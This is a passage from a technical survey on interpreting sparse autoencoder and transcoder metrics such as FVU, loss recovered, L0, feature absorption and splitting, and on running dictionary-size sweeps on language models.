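Here the $w_i$ are mostly zero, and $\text{Dense}(x)$ stands for anything that a small number of directions can't capture. If the SAE learns only the most common features, its error consists of the rarer features, $\text{Dense}(x)$ and any mistakes with the features it has learned. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part of the error is mainly $\text{Dense}(x)$ and features the SAE hasn't learned, while the nonlinear part is mainly the SAE's mistakes.

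They tested this interpretation on data with known components. They took an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, deleted some latents to imitate absent features, and added noise to the input or the output to imitate dense activity and mistakes. The estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for dense activity and 0.90 for mistakes. But the method failed when they built activations from 100,000 random directions instead. The estimate of nonlinear error should have stayed flat as they removed more features, but it rose and fell, even without added noise. The split therefore depends on how the real features are arranged, which is unknown.

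The word "nonlinear" can also mislead, because a linear feature can produce nonlinear error. Suppose a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1 exactly matches a feature's direction. At a feature strength of 0.5, the latent is inactive and the error is 0.5. At a strength of 2, the latent is active and the error is zero. No linear map can turn 0.5 into 0.5 and 2 into 0, so some of this error counts as nonlinear.

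The two parts differed only modestly in other tests. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, against 0.54 for the linear error, and their latents scored about five percentage points lower on auto-interpretability. This fits the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features, but the differences are small enough that both parts may be mixtures.

Engels and colleagues tried to choose active latents better by replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that picks latents separately for each activation. This lowered the total FVU by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor encoder is probably not the main source of the nonlinear error. Reconstructions from the preceding attention layer, MLP and residual stream did better, predicting 4–14% of that error.

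### Do SAE errors do unusual harm?

FVU treats all errors of the same length alike, but some may change the network's output more than others. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original. He measured the change in next-token predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose information that the model's predictions depend on.

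The random points may have been too easy a comparison. They lay in directions drawn evenly from the whole space, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that evenly drawn directions affected GPT-2 much less than directions drawn to match the mean and covariance of its activations.

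But this improved baseline had its own flaw. It moved from the current activation $x$ toward a random activation $x'$, and the direction $x' - x$ partly erases $x$ itself. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, used the difference between two unrelated activations instead:

$$x \;\to\; x + \epsilon\,\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\|x_1 - x_2\|}.$$

Lee and Heimersheim reran Gurnee's comparison on about 2 million tokens. Evenly drawn errors still did far less damage than the SAE's errors. Errors in the new directions did about as much damage as the SAE's at layer 6. In other layers, their effect was generally closer to the SAE's than that of evenly drawn errors, though the match varied considerably. Engels and colleagues say the original effect disappeared, which is slightly stronger than Lee and Heimersheim's conclusion, because they leave the differences between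 layers unexplained.

The rerun removes most of the reason to think that SAE errors are especially harmful, but it is not very reassuring about the SAEs. At layer 6, the errors did about as much harm as random changes of the same size in typical directions. They should have done less if training had kept what the model needs and discarded the rest.

Both the linear and the nonlinear part of the error harm the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size.

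### High variance with little effect, and the reverse

That proportionality holds on average over many directions, but individual directions can depart far from it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes one site where resampling the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the model after the first token. An ordinary SAE had used 593 latents for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

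A dictionary could also have a low FVU and miss most of what matters for a task. The survey recounts a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split vectors for particular concepts into a small component, chosen for its influence on later words, and a remainder. The small component typically held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's component put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A dictionary that missed only the small component could therefore have an FVU of 0.07. The models are proprietary, and nobody appears to have replicated the result.

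In Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 data, the first token of a text has the lowest relative reconstruction error in most layers, because its activation vector is more than ten times as long as the others. Yet replacing activations with reconstructions raises the model's loss more at that position than elsewhere. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model uses the large values mainly for attention from later tokens.

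Differences in FVU between dictionaries can mislead in the same way. *ReSAE* (2026) removes a linearly predictable part of the activations before training. Its SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six matched SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B to test how well the separate effects of latents predict their combined effect on behavior. FVU was almost useless for judging this property, since its rank correlation with wrong-sign predictions was between −0.11 and −0.01 across three tasks.

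Some reconstruction error can even improve a model's predictions. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), the model predicted text better with the reconstruction than with the original activations. *ScopeSAE* splits the residual into a part aligned with the model's predictions and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the aligned part back lowered the loss by 0.111, so omitting it had done some harm. *ScopeSAE* attributes the overall improvement to omitting the perpendicular part, though omitting either part raises the FVU.

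### Loss recovered as evidence

Since FVU can't show which errors matter, loss recovered looks like the obvious alternative, but it depends on its baseline too. The 98.8% in the invented log came from zeroing the activations, which raised the loss to 12.50. Suppose that replacing them with their mean raises it only to 4.50. Then the same SAE, with the same increase of 0.12, scores

$$1 - \frac{2.62 - 2.50}{4.50 - 2.50} = 94\%.$$

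Mean replacement is often the fairer baseline where $\gamma$ is large, because zeroing also removes the constant offset, and a dictionary shouldn't get much credit for restoring it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that published benchmarks differ in which baseline they use, so their percentages aren't comparable.

Average loss can also stay the same when the predictions change. A model might give the correct word a probability of 30% and one wrong word 60%. If the reconstruction moves that 60% to a different wrong word, the loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is large. Reporting KL divergence alongside the increase in loss makes such changes visible.

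Even a nearly perfect score on both measures doesn't show that the individual latents are the right ones, because both measures evaluate the reconstruction as a whole. The survey describes a comparison on models trained to play board games, where the true state of the board is known. One type of SAE scored better than another on loss recovered, but its latents matched facts about the board no better, and sometimes worse.

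### Dictionaries trained on medical text

An SAE can only learn features that occur in its training text, so changing the text should change the residual. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). They compared these with Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind had trained on general text.

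The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every L0 and scored higher on loss recovered. Some of their latents responded to taste sensations or infectious mononucleosis, while comparable examples from Gemma Scope included latents for the word "often" and for forms of "get". The network was the same in both cases, so a high FVU on medical text can mean that a general dictionary uses its latents for other things.

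The medical SAEs' residuals were also less linearly predictable, in both length and direction, which fits the idea that these SAEs had learned more of the features in the text. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the remaining error is smaller and more purely nonlinear. But they also report a higher $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$, which is a share of the activations' total variance, not of the error, so the nonlinear error rose even though the total error fell. The nonlinear part, which looked stable across dictionary sizes, evidently depends on the training data or recipe.

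The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject matter. The medical examples share a uniform question-and-answer format, which probably makes them easier to reconstruct than varied text, and the two groups used different training setups. A cleaner test would be to train two SAEs with the same setup and number of tokens, one on medical text and one on general text, then measure each on both kinds of text.

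### Reading a low, high or flat FVU

A low FVU shows that a few latents per token can rebuild most of the variance on the text tested. If one direction dominates that variance, the low FVU may only reflect how well the latents rebuild that direction. Korznikov and colleagues also showed on synthetic data that a dictionary can reach a low FVU without finding the right latents.

A high FVU means that this dictionary, at this L0, misses much of the variation in the activations on this text. It doesn't show whether the network's representations are the cause. If a linear map predicts much of the error, a larger dictionary or more relevant training text is worth trying first. The error may also affect the network's predictions less than a high FVU would lead one to expect, and the increase in loss measures that effect.

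An **FVU that stops falling** as the dictionary grows is the easiest result to overinterpret, because thousands of rare features could still be missing when the curve looks flat. On the fitted curve for Gemma 2 9B, going from 131,000 latents to a million lowers the FVU only from 0.25 to 0.22, and Engels and colleagues attribute the difference to features that the smaller dictionary lacked. The level at which the curve flattens depends on the number of active latents as well as the network. In Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, raising that number from 32 to 256 lowers the constant from about 0.20 to 0.17.

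The easiest way to check the 0.18 in the invented log is to recompute it without the first principal direction and without tokens that have extreme activations. If it rises to 0.50, the original number mostly reflected how well the SAE reconstructed a few large values. If it stays near 0.18, the next step is to fit the linear map $B$ on one set of texts and test it on another.

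## How results change with dictionary size and sparsity

If features that the SAE hasn't learned account for part of the 0.18, a larger dictionary should lower it. A researcher can train dictionaries of increasing size and plot FVU, or the number of concepts with a matching latent, against the number of latents. A curve that levels off at about 100,000 latents would not by itself show that the network has about 100,000 features.

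That conclusion holds only if training gives each feature exactly one latent. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) work out what would happen in that case. Suppose feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, always at strength 1. On those tokens, the feature adds 1 to the SAE's loss if it has no latent, and $\lambda$, the sparsity penalty for an active latent, if it has one. Giving the feature a latent reduces the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so $N$ latents reduce the loss most when they cover the $N$ most common features. Once every feature had a latent, more latents would not reduce the loss further.

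Even then, the end of the curve would be hard to see. If frequencies fall off as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss from features without a latent is

$$\sum_{i>N} p_i \;\propto\; N^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, going from 10,000 latents to a million lowers this loss from 1% to 0.1% of its value with a single latent. On an ordinary plot the curve would look flat from 10,000 onward, although the dictionary had learned 990,000 more features. (The constant that researchers often fit to such curves doesn't help, because it is an extrapolation too.)

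Real dictionaries also depart from one latent per feature, in several ways.

### Splits and combinations

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a small dictionary had a single latent for base64 text. In a larger dictionary, this latent was replaced by three, an example of feature splitting. One was for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The network was the same, so the extra latents don't show that it represents more, or whether it has one base64 variable, three, or a general one and three specific ones.

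Splits can also occur within one dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L" in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. They detect such splits by training a classifier on the best latent for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. For words starting with L, accuracy jumped when they added the second latent.

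A larger dictionary can also combine features. The earlier example had two colors and two shapes, so representing either the basic features or their combinations took four latents. Three colors and three shapes give six basic features and nine combinations. Suppose the six features have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, and the decoder columns have length 1.

| What the latents stand for | Latents needed | Active per object | L0 penalty | L1 penalty |
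|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colors and single shapes | 6 | 2 | $2\lambda$ | $2\lambda$ |
| Combinations such as "blue square" | 9 | 1 | $\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

The L1 penalty for a combination is $1.41\lambda$ because the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors has length $\sqrt{2}$. Either penalty favors the combinations once the dictionary is large enough to hold them, so the loss would level off at nine latents for a network with six variables. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, it would level off at 10,000 latents for 200 variables.

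### Moving latents between dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger dictionaries contain only splits and combinations of the latents in smaller ones, in which case the smaller ones would be missing nothing. The tests used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs. The paper calls a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

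SAE stitching adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it captures something the smaller dictionary missed and is called a *novel* latent. A *reconstruction* latent raises the error because the smaller dictionary already covered that part of the activation, which is now added twice. It has to replace the old latents that covered the same part.

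Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues compare decoder columns instead. They count a latent in the larger dictionary as novel if its decoder column has a cosine similarity below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma) with every column in the smaller dictionary. They link each remaining latent to the latents it resembles in the smaller dictionary, and swap each linked group as a whole.

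Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 were novel relative to an SAE with 768 latents, and the other 879 overlapped with latents in the smaller SAE. One of the novel latents fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on tokens where this latent fired than on other tokens, compared with a difference of 0.29 for the larger SAE.

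Leask and colleagues went from 768 latents to 12,288 in steps, first adding novel latents and then swapping groups of latents. Adding latents raised L0, swapping groups lowered it on average, and both lowered the average error. A larger dictionary therefore captures some new information and describes some old information more finely or sparsely, and an FVU curve combines the two effects.

The cosine shortcut can misclassify latents that combine features, though. A latent that combines two perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the GPT-2 threshold. With three features, the cosine falls to 0.58, so the latent would count as novel even if the smaller dictionary already had all three. Adding it to the smaller SAE and measuring the error would show that it isn't novel. Some latents could also count as novel only because the larger dictionary started from different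 random values, since two dictionaries of the same size trained with different seeds can share fewer than half of their latents.

### Dictionaries of dictionaries

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. To decompose them, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder columns of another SAE. Theirs had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to rebuild each of the 49,152 columns of a GPT-2 dictionary.

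The column of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Leask and colleagues tested the descriptions by giving a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick that latent's own description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

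The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Much of a large dictionary can therefore be approximated by sums of latents from a small one.

This is good evidence that the directions of latents in a large dictionary can be broken down further. It is weaker evidence about the network's variables, because the meta-SAE never receives the network's activations or outputs. A network could have a variable for Einstein that its later layers use as a unit, and still place its direction near those for scientists and Germany because the concepts are related. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder columns, so the named parts leave out much of each latent.

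Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of atomic features, and they advise choosing a size to suit the task. They studied two language models, using dictionaries smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet. A larger dictionary would add new latents but would also allow more latents that combine several features, so there is little reason to expect it to be both complete and atomic.

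### General latents with holes

The capital E in Einstein's decomposition may be an example of *feature absorption*, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should fire. Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on most tokens starting with S and identified them with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a linear classifier on the activations recognized its first letter.

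Another latent fired on "short" and its variants. Its decoder column had a cosine of 0.12 with the classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the main latent did on other words. Ablating it strongly reduced the model's preference for S when the prompt asked for the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the latent's column before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect.

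The sparsity penalty explains this. The word "short" always starts with S, so a faithful dictionary needs two active latents for it, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". If the "short" latent's decoder column contains both directions, the SAE can turn off the S latent and reconstruct the word just as well with a lower penalty.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs, and the rarer feature's latent combined the directions of both features.

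Absorption distorts activation density. The common feature is present on 25% of inputs, but its latent fires on only 20%. The average number of features present is $0.25 + 3 \times 0.05 = 0.40$, while the average number of active latents (L0) is 0.35. With four specific features that never occur together, each present on 5% of inputs and each with an absorbing latent, the general latent would fire on only 5% of inputs. With a fifth, the general latent would never fire and would be dead, even though its feature would still be present on 25% of inputs.

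Larger dictionaries have room for more specific latents, so a general latent's density can fall as the dictionary grows. This could bring some latents below the 10% threshold for dense latents. A decline in the number of dense latents across a sweep is therefore poor evidence that the dictionary is separating dense mixtures into their parts.

Absorption also complicates the search for pairs of general and specific latents. A common test counts how often the supposed general latent fires when the specific one does. After complete absorption, the two never fire together, so the test misses the pair. The test can also find pairs that don't exist. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a latent that fired on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning. It was active almost whenever certain specific latents were, so it passed as the general version of many unrelated concepts. They also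 require both decoder columns to point along the direction a linear classifier finds for the specific concept.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Sparsity did affect the first-letter latents' mistakes. They tended to miss cases at low L0 and to fire on words with other first letters at high L0.

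### When L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that latents learn the wrong directions when L0 is set incorrectly, and that setting it too low does the most harm. Researchers often treat L0 instead as a free choice that trades sparsity for reconstruction.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose features $f_0$ and $f_1$ have perpendicular directions of length one, and the SAE has an active latent for $f_1$ but none to spare for $f_0$. The decoder column that minimizes the squared error is the average difference between inputs with and without $f_1$:

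$$v_1 = f_1 + \big[P(f_0 \mid f_1) - P(f_0 \mid \text{not } f_1)\big]\,f_0.$$

The bracket is positive if the features tend to occur together and negative if they tend to occur apart. For example, if each feature is present on 40% of tokens, and $f_0$ is present on 60% of the tokens with $f_1$, then $f_0$ is present on about 27% of the tokens without $f_1$. The column for $f_1$ therefore includes 0.33 of $f_0$. This lowers the average squared error along $f_0$ from 0.24 to 0.21, so training leads to the mixed latent instead of the correct one.

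Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy version with five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, so were the components. Since training moved the SAE away from the correct solution, a bad starting point can't explain these errors.

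In a larger toy model with 50 features, an average of 11 were active at a time. When the SAE was trained at an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would have favored the SAE over the correct dictionary.

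For real networks, where the true L0 is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a score that needs no labels. They take a batch of $b$ tokens, compute the projection $v_i \cdot (x_t - b_{\text{dec}})$ of every token onto every decoder column, and sort the values from largest to smallest. The score $s_m$ is the value in position $m \cdot b$. With 32,768 latents and $m = 16{,}000$, the score is slightly above the median. In a clean dictionary, most latents are unrelated to a given token, so a value near the median should be close to zero. Latents that mix many features spread the projections out, which raises the score. In the toy model with 11 active features, the score was lowest at an L0 of 11.

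They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents at many L0 values, on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3.2 1B. In all three layers, the score rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, the score was lowest at an L0 of 200–250. Probes that used a small number of latents, tested on more than 100 tasks, were also most accurate near the L0 where the steep rise began. Most public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked have an L0 below 100. By this measure that would be too low, as would the L0 of 60 in the invented log.

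The agreement between the score and the probing tasks is encouraging, since the score uses no labels. But an L0 of 200–250 doesn't establish that Gemma has that many active features on an average token. The experiments used one dictionary size, and a larger dictionary might describe the same activation with fewer, more specific latents. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents appeared cleaner than at 200 while others were more mixed, so the best L0 may differ from latent to latent. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK at high L0.

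The best L0 also depends on the test. In the first-letter experiments on Gemma Scope, single latents had the best F1 scores at an L0 of 25–50 in layers 0–12 and 50–100 in later layers. Those experiments tested one narrow concept on a different set of SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from them. Still, they are a reason to include 200 in a sweep rather than target it in every layer.

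### Curved features and smooth curves

Some variables can't be represented by a single direction. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 latents whose combined output represents the days of the week as a cycle. Michaud and colleagues use the term *feature manifold* for a feature that varies along a curve or surface in several dimensions.

The simplest example is a single feature whose values lie on a circle. If $n$ latents each cover an equal arc and only one is active at a time, the average squared error for a circle of radius 1 is about $(\pi/n)^2/3$, or 5% with eight latents and 0.6% with 24. Michaud and colleagues saw this kind of tiling when they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, and the loss kept falling slightly until the dictionary had dozens of latents, all describing that one feature.

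In a dictionary with many features, every latent spent on a circle is unavailable for something rarer. Michaud and colleagues assume that feature $i$ contributes a loss of $p_i\,n_i^{-\beta}$ when it has $n_i$ latents, so $\beta$ measures how quickly extra latents stop mattering. The best allocation makes one more latent equally valuable everywhere, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

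The outcome depends on whether $\beta$ is larger or smaller than $\alpha$, the rate at which features become rarer.

| | Features with at least one latent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta > \alpha$ | $\propto N$ | $\propto N^{-\alpha}$ |
| $\beta < \alpha$ | $\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ | $\propto N^{-\beta}$ |

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents learns only five times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all others were simple, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. The loss follows a smooth power law in both rows of the table, so a smooth loss curve doesn't show that new latents represent new features.

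It is not yet known whether real SAEs behave this way. The best evidence against it comes from Michaud and colleagues' own synthetic tests. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same strength, the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew into the thousands, with a $\beta$ of about 0.05. When the strength varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. Features in real networks probably vary in strength too.

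The evidence on $\alpha$ is harder to interpret. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, latent density fell as a power law in rank, with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. Michaud and colleagues take these exponents to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5–0.7. But in their model the exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these SAEs in the harmless case. Neither interpretation is reliable, because splitting and absorption change the densities of latents without changing those of features.

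Tiling a manifold should also produce neighboring latents with nearly parallel decoder columns. Few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had such close neighbors. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one SAE with about 262,000 latents and found that each one's neighbor was dead, so the pairs weren't tiling a manifold. An SAE for the image network InceptionV1 had many more latents with close neighbors, but these could be duplicates.

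### What an expansion factor says about superposition

The expansion factor of a good dictionary doesn't reliably measure superposition. Even if an SAE with 16 latents per dimension works better than one with four, the network may not pack about 16 features into each dimension. Suppose a network represents colored shapes, with 100 possible colors and 100 possible shapes. It could give each of these 200 variables its own perpendicular direction in 200 dimensions, with no superposition. A sparsity penalty would still favor a dictionary of the 10,000 color-shape combinations, which has an expansion factor of 50.

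Recent research weakens the inference further, at least for MLP neurons. Dictionary learning became popular largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that they do. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, and roughly another 7% had two related jobs.

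Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed full of neurons that mixed arbitrary concepts. With an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. A network with limited capacity can thus use coarser variables instead of packing unrelated ones together. A dictionary with latents for particular kinds of car may then be finer-grained than the variables the network uses.

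The 90% figure is rough because, according to Cammarata, it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored. Other measurements broadly agree with it, however. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel, which makes its inputs look unrelated, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". The 1% concerns single occasions, so a neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts.

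*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, studied a model with many small expert MLPs, only a few of which run on each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the running experts' neurons on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, though some had several unrelated ones.

Understandable neurons don't necessarily give a short description of what the network is doing. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A dictionary with 60 active latents per layer gives a far shorter description, but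 its error is larger and its latents may not match the network's variables.

Superposition could also be common in the residual stream and rare among neurons, as Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. The residual stream needs more compression because every layer writes to it. A model with 26 layers of 9,216 neurons and a stream of 2,304 dimensions has 104 neurons per stream dimension. Even if each neuron had exactly one meaning, the stream would probably have to carry more variables than it has dimensions. Good results on the stream with an expansion factor of 16 are therefore compatible with neurons that each have one meaning, and they don't show how many features the stream holds.

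### Running a sweep

For the invented log, a reasonable sweep would cover three dictionary sizes (9,216, 36,864 and 147,456 latents), each at five L0 values (30, 60, 120, 240 and 480). That makes 15 dictionaries, plus a few repeats with new seeds.

1. Center the activations first, since a small centered dictionary can find more concepts than a larger uncentered one. Keep the text, the architecture and the other settings the same, and train each dictionary until its results stop changing.
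2. Plot the results against the number of live latents. Otherwise, a rising dead fraction can look like a limit on the number of features.
3. At each size, plot the decoder projection score and the accuracy of probes for labeled concepts against L0. If L0 changes during training, start high and lower it. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, SAEs that started too low never fully recovered.
4. Add latents from each dictionary to the next smaller one, one at a time, and count how many lower the error. Do the same with two seeds at one size, to find out how many would count as novel without any increase in size.
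5. Look for decoder columns that are nearly parallel, which may be duplicates or tiles on a manifold. For general latents, check which examples of the concept they miss and whether a more specific latent fires on those.

If the FVU at an L0 of 60 is 0.21, 0.18 and 0.17 for the three sizes, and the largest dictionary reaches 0.11 at an L0 of 240, the researcher can draw two conclusions about this text and recipe. Quadrupling the dictionary from 36,864 latents helps little at an L0 of 60, and the limit on active latents accounts for much of the remaining error. If the larger dictionary also has many more novel latents than a second seed would produce, the smaller one was missing information about the activations, even if the larger one barely reduced the FVU.

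These results don't show how many features the network has, because splits, combinations or tiles could all produce them. To support the claim that the smaller dictionary missed a variable the network uses, a researcher would need to find a specific novel latent that recurs across seeds and show that removing it changes the model's output as its description predicts.

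## Reading the same numbers for transcoders

Transcoders address a network's computation more directly than SAEs because they imitate an MLP instead of describing its activations. Their training logs contain the same statistics, but the numbers mean different things.

### Failing to imitate a computation

An SAE trained on an MLP's output takes that output as its input and reconstructs it from a sparse set of latents. A transcoder predicts the output from the MLP's input, so its FVU also includes any error in approximating the MLP's computation. If an SAE and a transcoder for the same MLP have the same L0, but the SAE's FVU is 0.15 and the transcoder's is 0.25, the difference doesn't show that the transcoder missed more features. It might detect every relevant feature but combine them incorrectly.

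Part of what an MLP does may be close to linear, and sparse latents are an awkward way to imitate a linear map. A *skip transcoder* adds a matrix for this part:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x.$$

According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), ordinary transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs, and adding a skip connection fixes this. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that at the same reconstruction loss, transcoders both with and without a skip connection generally had more interpretable latents than SAEs.

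The skip connection also makes the FVU harder to interpret. If a linear map alone has an FVU of 0.40 and the skip transcoder has 0.20, the latents may contribute only 20 of the 80 percentage points of variance explained. The linear map is therefore worth fitting first, with its FVU reported as a baseline.

Activation density also means something different for a transcoder. Each transcoder latent is a rule that adds a multiple of the decoder column $v_i$ to the output when the input matches the encoder row $u_i$, and its density is the share of tokens on which the rule applies. If a variable is present on every token but the MLP doesn't use it, an SAE on the MLP's input may need dense latents for it, while a transcoder needs none. But a transcoder without a skip connection may need dense latents to reproduce a linear operation that the MLP performs on every token.

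In a transcoder, L0 counts how many rules apply at once, but it still depends on the training recipe. *DifFRACT* (2026) used the same sparsity coefficient for two image generators. On image tokens, L0 ranged from 137 to 584 for FLUX.1[dev] and from 867 to 2,986 for Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium. The latents' activations were about ten times smaller for Stable Diffusion, so the same coefficient penalized them less. The difference in L0 is therefore poor evidence that Stable Diffusion's MLPs do more things at once.

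### Rules that the network doesn't have

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output well by a different method from the MLP's own. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On varied data, the transcoder learned these two rules for each coordinate. Olah then made 5% of the data one repeated point, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra latent that detected this point and produced the whole output, and the ordinary latents for the three coordinates stopped firing on it. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three, so training favors this memorization. The network has no special rule for the point, so the new latent's density reflects how often the point occurs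 in the data, not how the network works.

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to depart from the network's method, because each latent can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{(\ell')}.$$

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a hand-built network with two MLP layers that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). (XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.) The first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any of its 32 second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents worked like a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. All 32 second-layer latents would be counted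 as dead, even though the network can't produce its answer without its second layer.

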